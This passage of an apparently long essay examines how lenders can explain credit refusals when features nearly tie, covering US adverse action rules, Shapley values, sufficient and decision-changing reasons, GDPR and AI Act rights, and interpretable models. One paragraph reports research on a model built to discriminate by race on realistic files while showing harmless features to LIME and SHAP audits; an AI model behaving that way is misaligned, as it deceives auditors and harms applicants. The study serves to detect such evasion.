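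The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*, a list on the agency's website), along with 65 other documents. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* reports that acting director Russell Vought cited both a policy of issuing guidance only when necessary and a reduction in enforcement. Vought called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but wrote that the agency should not rely on the documents during its review. The National Consumer Law Center has advised consumer lawyers on how to keep using them in court (NCLC, 2025).

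Withdrawing the circulars did not remove the duties they interpreted. The statute, Regulation B's notice rule and the official commentary all remained, including the requirement that the reasons accurately describe the factors the lender scored. But the CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the new rule took effect on July 21. It ended liability for lending policies that have discriminatory effects without discriminatory intent, narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricted credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, note that the rule left the notice requirements in place.

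Two civil rights and community development groups sued over those three changes on October 29, 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The suit does not concern the notice rule either, so in early December 2026 a lender still has the same two methods for choosing A's principal reasons.

From January 1, 2027, Colorado banks will have to show customers all the data that an AI system used to refuse them a loan, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). This is in addition to the federal notice. Applicant A still won't learn which entries mattered most, but a lender will no longer be able to hide an entry by choosing another in its place.

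### What a faithful notice must disclose

The approved methods date from a time of simple scorecards, and lenders with machine-learning models need some way to tell whether a short list matches what the model did, which researchers call faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues show that common tests of faithfulness can contradict each other, ranking the same two explanations of an output in opposite orders. They trace the disagreement to the explanations, because a list of features can mean either that the decision depended on them or that they were enough to produce it. Lenders have to decide which meaning they intend before they can check whether the list is accurate.

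Suppose applicant B's notice names any four of the eight features. Raising all four to 10 would bring B's total to 60, so the refusal depended on them jointly. But raising the other four to 10 would also bring the total to 60, so the four named features were not enough to guarantee a refusal. The notice is therefore accurate on the first reading but not the second. To be accurate on both, it would have to name at least seven features.

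Shanklin and colleagues use the purposes of the notice to settle such questions. Congress wanted to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their reasons, which works only if lenders must give the real reasons rather than innocuous ones. The notice should also show applicants where they fell short, so that they can improve or correct a mistake. A faithful notice must therefore name features that the model used and that counted against the applicant, though it is harder to decide which of them to name first.

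Their test case is a procedure that Wells Fargo researchers proposed and the bank later sought to patent. It groups related features, such as several measures of credit history, into reasons that an applicant could understand. It then compares the refused applicant with an approved reference profile and divides the difference between their scores among the groups, using a version of the Shapley value. The notice lists the groups with the largest shares. On a scorecard that simply adds points, each feature's share is the applicant's shortfall on it, so the CFPB's two methods are the same calculation with different reference profiles.

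The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated the procedure with a strong profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile near the cutoff, because the notice should explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and the applicant needs to know what would have qualified. By that argument, the CFPB's first method is better than its second, and A should be told about features 1 to 4.

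The Wells Fargo researchers also consider comparing the refused applicant with the closest point on the cutoff, which seems to fit Shanklin and colleagues' reasons even better than the average of people who barely passed. For Applicant A, though, if one allows fractions of a point and measures in a straight line, that closest point is an eighth of a point higher on every feature, so all eight features tie again. The average of barely approved applicants produced a clear list of four because it brought in facts about other people, and the shortfalls differ less as the comparison stays closer to A's own file.

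Models that do more than add points raise a further difficulty, which Shanklin and colleagues leave open. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the 4 equally between the two interacting features, so each gets 2, and a notice that gives two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting feature alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting late payments or inquiries would. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

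Ranking features by the effect of changing each one alone would work in this case but fail in another. Suppose a model applies a penalty whenever at least one of two features is bad. If both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the method attributes none of the penalty to either feature. This is a simpler version of Applicant B's problem. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender who divides joint effects should give some argument for using that division to decide what applicants hear first, but they don't offer a ranking rule.

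## The case for dividing the credit or listing every alternative

A lender needs a rule for ranking reasons only if its notice leaves some of them out. Two kinds of explanation are meant to include every reason. One gives every feature a number, so tied features get equal numbers. The other lists every set of features that could have reversed the decision if changed, or every set that was enough to guarantee it.

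### Equal shares for equal features

The usual way to divide credit is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for people who earn something together and have to split it. If the members joined the group one at a time, each would add some amount to its earnings. That amount can depend on who has already joined, so each member's share is the average of the amounts they would add over every possible order of joining.

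In an explanation, features take the place of members and the model's output takes the place of earnings. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give the formula. Write n for the number of features, S for any set of features without feature i, |S| for the number of features in S, and v(S) for the output one would expect from the features in S alone. Feature i's share is

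φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every possible S. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before feature i. The second is what feature i then adds.

The Shapley value is the only rule that splits the whole amount and has three further properties. Two features that always add the same amount get equal shares. A feature that never adds anything gets nothing. If the output is the sum of two parts, a feature's share is the sum of its shares in the parts.

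To apply the rule to the two refused applicants, let v(S) be 1 if the lender would refuse someone with the applicant's real scores on the features in S and a 10 on each of the rest, and 0 if it would approve them. For applicant A, v changes from 0 to 1 only when the last of the eight features is added. Each feature comes last in an eighth of the orders, so each gets a share of 1/8. For applicant B, v changes when the seventh feature is added. Each feature comes seventh in an eighth of the orders, so B's shares are also 1/8.

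Dividing the credit into eight equal shares describes either applicant's tie better than listing four features could. With equal shares, nobody would conclude that income mattered more than length of employment, and the lender can't pick the reasons that suit it. But A and B get identical explanations, even though one more point on any feature would have been enough for A and no change to a single feature could have helped B.

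### How close a feature comes to deciding the case

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a factor's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the fewest other changes needed to make that factor a but-for cause. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each of the winner's voters could have reversed the result alone, so each has a degree of 1. If the vote is 11 to 0, five other people would have to switch sides before one voter's switch could reverse the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

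Each of Applicant A's features has a degree of 1 because no other change is needed. Applicant B needs two features raised to 10, so k is 1 and each feature has a degree of 1/2.

A's degrees of responsibility add up to 8 and B's to 4, so they are not shares of a whole. The definition measures how much the refusal depended on a feature, not how bad the feature's value was. B has lower degrees of responsibility despite its lower scores because its refusal depended little on any one feature. "Responsibility" has no moral meaning here, since Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives open to a person.

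*Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (Bertossi, Li and colleagues, 2020) adapts the idea to models like those that lenders use. It first deals with features that pass the but-for test only because of an unusual case. Suppose a bank refuses Alice but once approved a customer who differed from her only in being born in Luxembourg. Her birthplace passes the test, but it explains the refusal poorly, because the bank refused nearly everyone else who differed from her only in birthplace. The paper's score therefore takes the average effect of giving Alice other people's values for a feature and divides it by k + 1.

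They tried this on a public dataset from FICO, a US credit scoring company, with a model that uses 23 features. The model classed 1,020 people in the test data as high risk. The researchers allowed k to be at most 1, and with that limit no feature got a score for 101 of these people. This means that changing one or two features could have reversed the prediction for about nine people in ten. The remaining cases are more overdetermined than Applicant B's, because no such change would have reversed them. This is only one model, which the researchers rebuilt from an incomplete published description, but it suggests that even when a model uses many features, changing one or two can be enough to reverse most of its decisions.

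### Payment history in two copies

Dividing credit can hide the main reason for a decision. Suppose payment history accounts for 10 points of an applicant's shortfall and income for 7. If the lender stores payment history as two nearly identical features, such as the share of bills paid on time over the past 12 months and over the past 13, and each accounts for 5 points, income tops the list. A notice that gives only one reason would then leave out payment history, even though it still accounts for 10 points in total.

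Credit can also be split between copies when the model ignores one of them. Methods based on the Shapley value differ in how they fill in missing features. Some do so without regard to the features already present, so a copy that the model ignores gets no credit. Others predict the missing features from those present. The ignored copy then gets credit for the information it gives about the original, and Kumar and colleagues show that two exact copies get equal shares. They add that if only one copy is a sensitive feature, two fairness audits of the same model can reach different results, depending on whether they count both copies as features.

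Adding up the copies' shares afterwards does not always restore the original ranking. Suppose that knowing only an applicant's income lowers the expected score by 3 points, knowing only the payment history lowers it by 4, and knowing both lowers it by 13, because the model penalises the combination. The Shapley value gives income 6 and payment history 7. With an exact copy of payment history in the file, the formulas in Kumar and colleagues give income 7 and each copy 3, so income still ranks above the copies' total of 6. Income's share rises because it is now more likely to be added after some version of payment history, and so receives more of the credit for the combination.

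*MinShap* (2026) describes a related case in which one feature influences a second, which influences a third, and only the third affects the outcome directly. Someone who knows the third feature learns nothing more about the outcome from the first. The first still gets a positive Shapley value, because it is informative in the orders that add it before the other two.

One reply is to group related features before dividing the credit. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, apply the same formula with whole groups as the members. In the example with the combination penalty, this treats the two copies as one and restores the original result of 6 and 7. Jullum and colleagues point out that strongly related features are the norm in most applied fields, and that leaving them ungrouped produces many small shares that are hard to interpret. Grouping also greatly reduces computation,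 since the number of terms in the formula doubles with each additional member. Sorting 50 features into five groups cuts the work by a factor of more than ten trillion. Grouping is now available in statistical software such as *shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python.

The difficulty is choosing the groups. Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping features either by practical meaning or by how strongly they depend on each other statistically. They acknowledge that there is "no gold standard" and that it may help to explain the same prediction with several groupings. In a near-tie, the grouping can determine which group or feature ranks first. On each of the eight features, Applicant B is 1.25 points below the average of people who only just passed. If the lender groups five of the features as "credit history" and leaves the other three separate, credit history leads by 6.25 to 1.25, only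 because it contains more features. Combining a different five would produce a different leader. Grouping is a fair correction when several features record the same fact, but when they record different facts, it favors whichever subject the lender asks most about.

The model for the FICO data, for example, sorts its 23 features into ten groups, and the explanation method designed for it ranks the groups first and then the features within the top groups. For one person whom Bertossi and colleagues examined, a summary estimate of credit risk had the highest score of any feature, and raising it from 61 to 81 would have reversed the prediction. The method ranked it third, behind two features about late payments, because the late-payment group had a higher total. Changing either of those two features would not have reversed the prediction.

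A lender also decides how finely to divide a single feature. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) reports that merging categories of race and retraining the model lowered the average SHAP value of race. Merging them into "white" and "all others" lowered the average only slightly, but the proportion of people for whom race ranked first dropped sharply.

Kumar and colleagues discuss another response to the problem of copies, which is to average only over orders in which causes arrive before their effects, so that a feature derived entirely from another gets no credit. This requires knowing which features cause which, and the shares are sensitive to how much is known. The method also lacks the guarantee that made the Shapley value attractive for near-ties, that features which always add the same amount get the same share.

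### What a single number per feature cannot express

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, argue that even correctly calculated weights do not explain a decision. In their first example, a system makes a positive decision when a score is at least 1. The first and second features add 1 point each, and each adds 10 more if the third is also present. With all three features, the score is 22 and the Shapley values are 6, 6 and 10.

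The third feature seems to matter most, but removing it leaves a score of 2 and the answer is still yes, while removing the first two leaves a score of 0 and changes the answer to no. Anyone who subtracted the first two weights from 22 would expect 10 to remain and wrongly predict a yes.

One can divide credit for the yes-or-no decision instead of the score, as in the calculation of 1/8 for A and B. In this example, the weights become 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and the third feature correctly gets no credit. But the weights would be the same under a rule that required both of the first two features. Losing either one would then change the decision, whereas in the original example only losing both does. Fernández-Loría and colleagues attribute the problem to averaging. A feature's effect depends on which others are present, and they see no reason why its average effect over all orders of adding the features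 should explain a single decision. In a third example, a feature's positive and negative effects cancel out, so its weight is zero even though removing it would reverse the decision.

They found the same pattern in data from Lending Club, a platform that matched borrowers with investors. They took 71,938 loans, trained a model on 70% of them to predict default, and simulated a lender that refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 23%. For one refused applicant, they let only the loan amount and income vary. Changing either to the average would have been enough for approval, and SHAP gave each a weight of 1/2. When they lowered the risk limit by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed both changes to be approved, but the weights stayed at 1/2.

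Fernández-Loría and colleagues accept that the designers of these methods meant them to explain predictions, not decisions. If a scorecard only adds points, a lender can answer much of the objection by dividing the score among the features and stating the gap to the cutoff. B's differences from people who only just passed add up to the 10 points that B needed, and A's add up to 1, so a reader can tell that A nearly passed. This does not work for models that reward or penalise combinations of features, because the effect of removing several features is no longer the sum of their shares.

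Their own proposal is to list sets of features that reverse the decision when every feature in the set changes to a chosen comparison value, such as the average. No smaller part of a set may be enough to reverse it. In their data, SHAP ranked the loan amount first for both Loan 1 and Loan 4, but the lists for the two loans had only one set in common, the loan amount alone. Asking for an average amount would have brought approval in both cases. An average income would also have been enough by itself for the Loan 4 applicant, but the Loan 1 applicant would have needed another change as well, such as a longer credit history.

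Copies of a feature distort these lists too. Lending Club stores an applicant's credit score as the top and bottom of a narrow range, which amounts to recording it twice. Loan 4 has 15 sets, of which 11 combine one end of this range with other features and one contains only the two ends. If the range is treated as a single feature, changing the credit score is enough by itself, the 11 combinations become redundant, and four sets remain. Duplicating a feature therefore makes it appear in too many of the listed sets, whereas in a table of weights it gets too little credit.

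The comparison value matters even more. Fernández-Loría and colleagues repeated the exercise with the values expected of otherwise similar approved applicants. Loan 1 then had one set instead of six, and Loan 4 had one instead of 15. Both sets contained only income, which was about $33,000 too low. The invented scorecard is just as sensitive. When features can rise to 10, A has eight sets of one feature and B has 28 sets of two. When they can only move to 6.25, the average for people who barely passed, A needs any four of the first seven features, giving 35 sets, and B has one set containing all eight.

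### Two lists that determine each other

The other kind of list contains the sufficient reasons. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) illustrates these with a college that admits people who passed the entrance exam and also have high grades, work experience or a previous application. Greg passed the exam, has worked and has applied before, but his grades are not high. He has two sufficient reasons for admission: the exam with the work experience, and the exam with the previous application. Susan passed the exam and has high grades, but she has no work experience or previous application, so she has only one sufficient reason.

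Darwiche and Hirth allow the word "because" only when a decision has exactly one sufficient reason. They can say that the college admitted Susan because she passed the exam and has high grades, but they cannot say the same kind of thing about Greg, whose decision has more than one sufficient reason. By this standard, a lender could tell Applicant A "we refused you because of these eight scores", but could not give Applicant B an explanation of that form. Adverse action notices are based on the assumption that lenders can always give one.

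A set of features is decision-changing if some change to all of them would reverse the decision and no smaller part of the set could do so. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, prove that anyone with the full list of sufficient reasons can work out the full list of decision-changing sets, and vice versa. A decision-changing set must include at least one feature from every sufficient reason, because any reason it missed would still fix the decision. The decision-changing sets are exactly the sets that meet this requirement with no feature to spare. Likewise, the sufficient reasons are exactly the sets that include a feature from every decision-changing set with none to spare.

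Applicant B has eight sufficient reasons, each of which leaves out a different feature. Changing income alone doesn't change the decision, because the reason that leaves out income still holds. Changing any two features breaks all eight reasons, because each reason includes at least one of the two, so B's decision-changing sets are the 28 pairs. Conversely, a sufficient reason must include at least one feature from every pair, so it can leave out only one feature. Applicant A's only sufficient reason contains all eight features, and changing any one of them breaks it.

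| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley share of the refusal, each feature | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Degree of responsibility, each feature | 1 | 1/2 |
| Decision-changing sets | 8 single features | 28 pairs |
| Sufficient reasons | 1 set of eight | 8 sets of seven |

A lender therefore has to calculate only one of the lists, although applicants would use them differently. An applicant who wants to reapply needs the decision-changing sets, while one who suspects that the lender held the wrong things against them would learn more from the sufficient reasons.

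### Too many reasons to list

Greg's two reasons fit in a sentence, but such lists can grow extremely fast. In *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) studied models that reach a decision through a series of yes-or-no questions, in which each answer determines the next question. They prove that a tree with n different questions can give every applicant at least (3/2)^((n+1)/2) sufficient reasons, rounded down, even if each applicant answers only log₂(n + 1) of the questions. In such a tree with 63 questions, each applicant answers six and has more than 430,000 sufficient reasons. Those six answers are enough to fix the decision, but so are many combinations that involve questions the applicant never had to answer.

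They also counted reasons on real datasets. On a lending dataset, the median number of sufficient reasons per case was about 460 trillion, and a typical reason contained 16 conditions, such as an income above a certain amount. The median number of decision-changing sets was only 157, typically with three conditions each. A decision tree cannot have very many of these sets, because each one comes from a branch that ends in the opposite decision.

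Scorecards have no such limit. If Applicant B's scorecard had 80 features instead of 8, with a cutoff of 500 and 5 points for B on each feature, any 61 of the scores would be enough to guarantee the refusal, and raising any 20 to the maximum would reverse it. That makes about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ sufficient reasons and 3.5 × 10¹⁸ decision-changing sets, even though the model only adds points. Listing every alternative is practical for a short scorecard or a modest tree, but not when many features are nearly tied.

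The simplest option is to report one sufficient reason. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) notes that the result then depends on the order in which the program tries the features. Suppose a program starts with all eight of Applicant B's features and removes any that the decision doesn't need. It removes the first one it tries, since the other seven are enough, and then has to keep the rest. B's explanation would omit income if the program tried income first.

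Asking for the smallest reason doesn't help B, whose reasons all have seven features. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) gives a fast method for finding a smallest reason in models that add up weighted features. It takes the features in order of how much each one protects the decision against changes in the others, and stops once the remaining features can't change the decision. The researchers prove that no smaller set would do. When features are tied, though, an arbitrary rule must still decide which one to leave out. Size can narrow the choice much more on real data. In the lending data of Audemard and colleagues, the median case had only three reasons of the smallest size, though they also prove that some trees can have exponentially many.

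### A few different routes

A lender could instead offer a few decision-changing sets that differ from each other, as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggested. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan developed a method for this in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2020). The user chooses how many altered files to request, and the method looks for files that get the desired output, are close to the real file and are far from each other. It measures diversity with the determinant of a matrix whose entries are 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance between two of the altered files. For two files, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as d grows.

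Suppose Applicant B's lender asks for four files and considers only the 28 pairs of features. The most diverse choice is four pairs with no feature in common, such as 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8. The lender can then mention all eight features within the customary four reasons, and B learns that changing any one of the four pairs would have been enough. This is much better than a notice that lists four features and omits the other four.

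The lender still has to choose among 105 ways to split eight features into four pairs, all equally diverse. This choice does less harm than the one behind an ordinary short list, because every feature appears, but B may wrongly think that income has to improve together with the feature it was paired with. Applicant A has eight one-feature routes, and a lender who offers four of them has 70 equally diverse choices, each of which omits half the features.

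Fernández-Loría and colleagues prefer to select explanations by relevance. Their search assigns a cost to changing each feature and looks first for the sets that move the score most per unit of cost. If a system warns a man that he is at high risk of a heart attack, telling him that a woman would have got no warning does not help him. Setting an infinite cost on changing sex excludes that explanation and leaves room for one based on several small changes of habit. But someone has to set the costs, and, as Barocas and colleagues warned, a list of easy changes can hide a trait that counted against the person.

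### Summaries of the whole list

Audemard and colleagues propose summarising all the sufficient reasons, rather than choosing among them, by reporting the features that appear in every reason and those that appear in at least one. In the lending data, the median was 8 conditions for the first set and 226 for the second. A borrower could read the eight, each of which is a but-for cause. The summary is least useful in a case like Applicant B's, where every feature appears in some reason but none appears in all of them.

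A finer summary gives the proportion of sufficient reasons that include each feature. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) recommends this as an alternative to reporting one smallest reason, and calls it an unbiased measure of influence. Each of B's features appears in seven of the eight reasons, so it scores 7/8, while each of A's scores 1.

*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) compares three methods for turning the list of sufficient reasons into feature scores. In its example, a bank approves anyone who is over 20 and borrowing for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than $50,000 in the bank. An applicant who meets all three conditions has three sufficient reasons. If the bank mentions only age and purpose, the applicant cannot tell whether the credit score played any part, although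 it would have been enough alone. The first method counts the reasons that contain a feature, the second also counts them but gives shorter reasons more weight, and the third uses only the shortest reason that contains the feature. The last two methods rank the credit score and bank balance above age and purpose, while the first ties all four.

These scores have a practical advantage over LIME and SHAP, which test a model on artificial files that may not resemble any real person's. Biradar and colleagues used a model built to exploit this weakness. It based its decisions on race when a file looked realistic and on harmless features when it did not. On data about criminal defendants in Florida, SHAP ranked race as the most important feature for about 42% of people. In a similar test, LIME never ranked race among the top three. The scores based on sufficient reasons ranked it first for at least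 84% of people in both tests.

They do not settle how to measure importance, though. The third score is named after Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, but it is 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient reason that contains the feature. It gives each of Applicant A's features 1/8 and each of B's 1/7, whereas the original definition gives A's features 1 and B's 1/2. The order reverses because the third score uses sufficient reasons and the original definition uses decision-changing sets. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) adds that two of the three scores order features unsatisfactorily in some simple models.

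Biradar and colleagues also prove that no score of this kind can always add up to 1 if it treats features alike, gives nothing to features that appear in no reason, depends only on the reasons that contain the feature, and never falls when more of those reasons are added. For example, if income alone is enough to fix a decision and nothing else matters, income must get the full 1. If length of employment would also have been enough alone, the reasons that contain income are the same as before, so income keeps its 1. Length of employment gets 1 as well, for a total of 2. For the scores to be shares of a fixed total, a feature's score must therefore be able to fall when another sufficient cause appears, even though the feature's own reasons are unchanged.

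A summary can also be a condition instead of a set of numbers. Darwiche and Hirth combine all of Greg's reasons in one condition, that he passed the exam and either had applied before or had work experience. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) does the same for a patient whose diagnosis follows from high blood pressure together with either a normal heart rate or one other finding. For Applicant B, the condition is that at least seven of the eight scores have their actual values. For the scorecard with 80 features, it is that at least 61 features have their actual values, which covers more than 10¹⁸ sufficient reasons. The condition is this short only because the features are tied. If their scores and ranges varied, it might need many clauses.

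*Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* then asks whether a looser condition would justify a decision better, since the patient would have received the same diagnosis whether their heart rate was high or normal. The lender would likewise have refused B for any seven scores of 5 or less, not only for scores of exactly 5. If the condition is loosened until it covers every file the lender would refuse, it becomes "a total below 50", which is the lender's own rule.

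## The case for explaining the whole rule or simplifying the model

The explanation "a total below 50" is shorter than any list of Applicant B's sufficient reasons, and a lender who gives it doesn't have to choose among features. It also covers every applicant, whereas the explanations discussed so far each describe one refusal. Some critics conclude that explaining single outcomes is a mistake, and that lenders should instead describe the whole rule or use one so simple that it needs no separate explanation.

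### Describing the rule

Selbst and Barocas distinguish logic-based explanations, which describe the rule, from outcome-based ones. US adverse action notices are outcome-based because lenders must name the factors they scored but don't have to describe how or why any of them counted against the applicant.

A logic-based explanation for Applicant A could be very short: "We give up to 10 points for each of these eight features and approve anyone with 50. You scored 6 on seven of them and 7 on the eighth, which makes 49." Selbst and Barocas recommend almost exactly this for Taylor's imaginary scorecard. They write that it might be impossible to pick out four principal reasons, but that the applicant would learn much more from hearing what the eight factors were, that each carried points, and that the total fell one point short.

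From those two sentences, A can work out that one more point on any feature would have been enough. Applicant B, given the same rule and a total of 40, can work out that improving one feature would not have been enough, but top marks on any two would have. The lender doesn't have to list B's 28 pairs or choose a few. It also doesn't have to rank the features, so the choice of average no longer matters.

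A would still need the table that converts income or years in a job into points. That table is the hard part of explaining the real scorecard that Taylor described, which had odd scores for length of residence. Selbst and Barocas seem undecided about whether such detail helps. When they discuss US notices, they expect the complete rules to overwhelm an applicant. When they discuss logic-based explanation, they say that a paragraph can convey the full complexity of the residence rule, while a standard reason such as "length of residence" would often be useless. Both views may be right, since a paragraph can explain one strange rule but not a scorecard full of them.

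If the model only adds points, its rule can be stated in one sentence even with 500 features, although the table of points would fill a booklet. The lender could also tell the applicant how large the shortfall was and that no feature accounted for more than one percent of it. The applicant would then know that many features mattered almost equally, which they could not learn from a list of four features.

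Models that score combinations of features are harder to describe, because there is no agreed way to measure how much each feature contributed to a decision. Selbst and Barocas discuss methods that approximate a complex model with a simpler one, such as a decision tree, and describe the simpler model instead. This sometimes works well, but for a very complex model the tree may need too many branches for anyone to read, and a smaller tree would describe a rule the lender did not apply.

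Describing the whole rule can also help expose discrimination. A notice covers only the applicant's own case, so a woman who is refused cannot see from it whether the lender refuses women more often. Selbst and Barocas point out that a lender who uses a feature as a stand-in for race or sex can honestly cite it as a reason without revealing its real role. In a near-tie, the lender can leave the stand-in out by naming other features that mattered about as much. If the lender has to disclose the whole rule, the stand-in appears in it and anyone can object. But Selbst and Barocas warn that reading a rule rarely shows whether it harms one group more than another, because that depends on how common each feature is in each group. A rule can also look discriminatory and turn out to be justified.

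### Records of how the model was built

People usually judge a rule by whether it makes sense to them. Selbst and Barocas think this works for obviously good and obviously bad rules but not for strange ones, and machine learning is valuable largely because it finds valid patterns that nobody would have guessed. They therefore propose that developers also document what they were trying to achieve and under what constraints, how this shaped the model, and how staff use its output. A company could publish this record as an impact assessment or keep it private until, for example, a court orders disclosure.

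A lender that wants to avoid defaults will train its model to predict defaults, while one that wants to maximise profit will predict profit, so the two may score the same applicant differently. A lender that hopes to reach people whom other lenders overlook may pay for extra data about them. Lenders can also use identical predictions differently. In a deliberately simplified example, one lender automatically rejects anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 50 percent, while a local credit union sends everyone between 40 and 60 percent to a loan officer.

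That last choice could matter to Applicant A as much as any of the eight features. Applicant A missed the cutoff by one point, and a lender that reviewed borderline files by hand might have approved the loan. The applicant could not learn from the scorecard alone why this lender has no such review, but might learn it from a record of how the lender decided to use its scores.

Documentation is most useful when the model is too complex to follow, because people can read it without understanding the model. A regulator could use it to find out whether the lender tried a smaller model and how much accuracy it would have lost. The regulator could also check when the lender chose its method for ranking reasons, and so whether it picked the method to suit the results. But documentation doesn't tell Applicant B how to get a loan, and a lender writing about its own conduct has an interest in looking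 careful. Selbst and Barocas themselves say only that such records can "sometimes" justify a model.

### What European law asks for

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the main European example of a law that requires logic-based explanation. Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions about them that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly serious effects. Selbst and Barocas, writing in 2018 when the regulation had only just taken effect, read this as a duty to explain how a model works in general.

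In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice gave the duty a wider meaning. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The court held that people like CK have a right to an explanation of both the mechanism and its result in their own case. So a European lender has to describe, at least in part, both the rule and the outcome.

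An expert appointed by the Austrian court had recommended giving CK something close to a full scorecard, with her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different people receive the same value. The Court of Justice did not make this the standard. It ruled that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release about the judgment, adds that the person must be able to understand how the company used that data.

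In a near-tie, meeting one of these requirements can make it harder to meet the other. Naming only four of Applicant A's eight features would probably fall short, because A could not tell that the lender had used the other four. Printing a table of 500 features would probably fail too, because it is not concise. The two-sentence explanation of A's score, together with the names of the eight features, seems to satisfy both requirements. It is much less clear what would satisfy them for a model with hundreds of interacting features, but the court added that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining.

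The court also suggested that it could be enough to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, and the lender would still have to choose among many correct ones. A lender could avoid choosing by stating the required change in points, such as "ten more points, from at least two features", but only if its model adds up points to reach a score.

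CK's case involved a supposed tie, because Dun & Bradstreet had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this did not let her understand how the company had arrived at its forecast. The Court of Justice held that the company had to explain any difference between the real assessment and the equally weighted one. A lender would therefore have to describe how it really combined the data, rather than just reply that everything counted equally. The description might confirm the tie or show that there was none.

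Companies often object that their scoring rules are trade secrets. Under the judgment, a company that makes this objection must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the court ruled that the GDPR does not allow this.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, contains a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of most of the "high-risk" AI systems on the Act's list, including those that assess creditworthiness. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". Unlike the GDPR right, this right applies even if the decision is not fully automated. The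 law firm Steptoe notes that it does not apply where other EU law already provides for the explanation, so it should matter most when an employee makes the decision with an AI system's help.

The phrase "main elements" raises the same problem as "principal reasons" in US law. If eight features matter equally, either all of them are main elements or none is. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues for a broad reading that would include the specific data used and how they led to the outcome. Under that reading, a lender would have to tell A about all eight features.

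Article 86 formally applied from August 2, 2026, along with most of the Act, but it is uncertain when anyone will be able to use it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, amendments adopted that summer postponed the rules that classify listed systems as high-risk until December 2, 2027, so lenders can argue that no system counts as high-risk until then. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, also exempts high-risk systems already in use on that date unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2030. A private lender that keeps its present scorecard may therefore never owe Applicant A an explanation under Article 86, although it would still have duties under the GDPR.

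### Models that need no separate explanation

Lenders could stop using complex models instead of finding better ways to describe them. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin argues that if a simple explanation matched a complex model in every case, the explanation could replace the model. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the people who receive it can't tell whether their case is one of them. Rudin also denies that simple models have to be less accurate, at least for orderly data with meaningful features, such as credit files.

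In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, the legal scholars Babic and Cohen (2023) object to post hoc explanations on similar grounds. They argue that such explanations are not unique, not sincere, and produced after the fact, so people cannot rely on them to plan what to do next or to learn the actual reasons for a decision. People cannot use them to assign blame either, since that usually requires knowing what moved the decision-maker at the time. Babic and Cohen call the methods "insincere-by-design" and prefer simple models, usually ones that add up features, and small decision trees. Unlike Rudin, they stress that this preference can reduce accuracy, because in some fields the most accurate models can't be made simple. They would rather face that trade-off openly than pretend that post hoc explanations avoid it.

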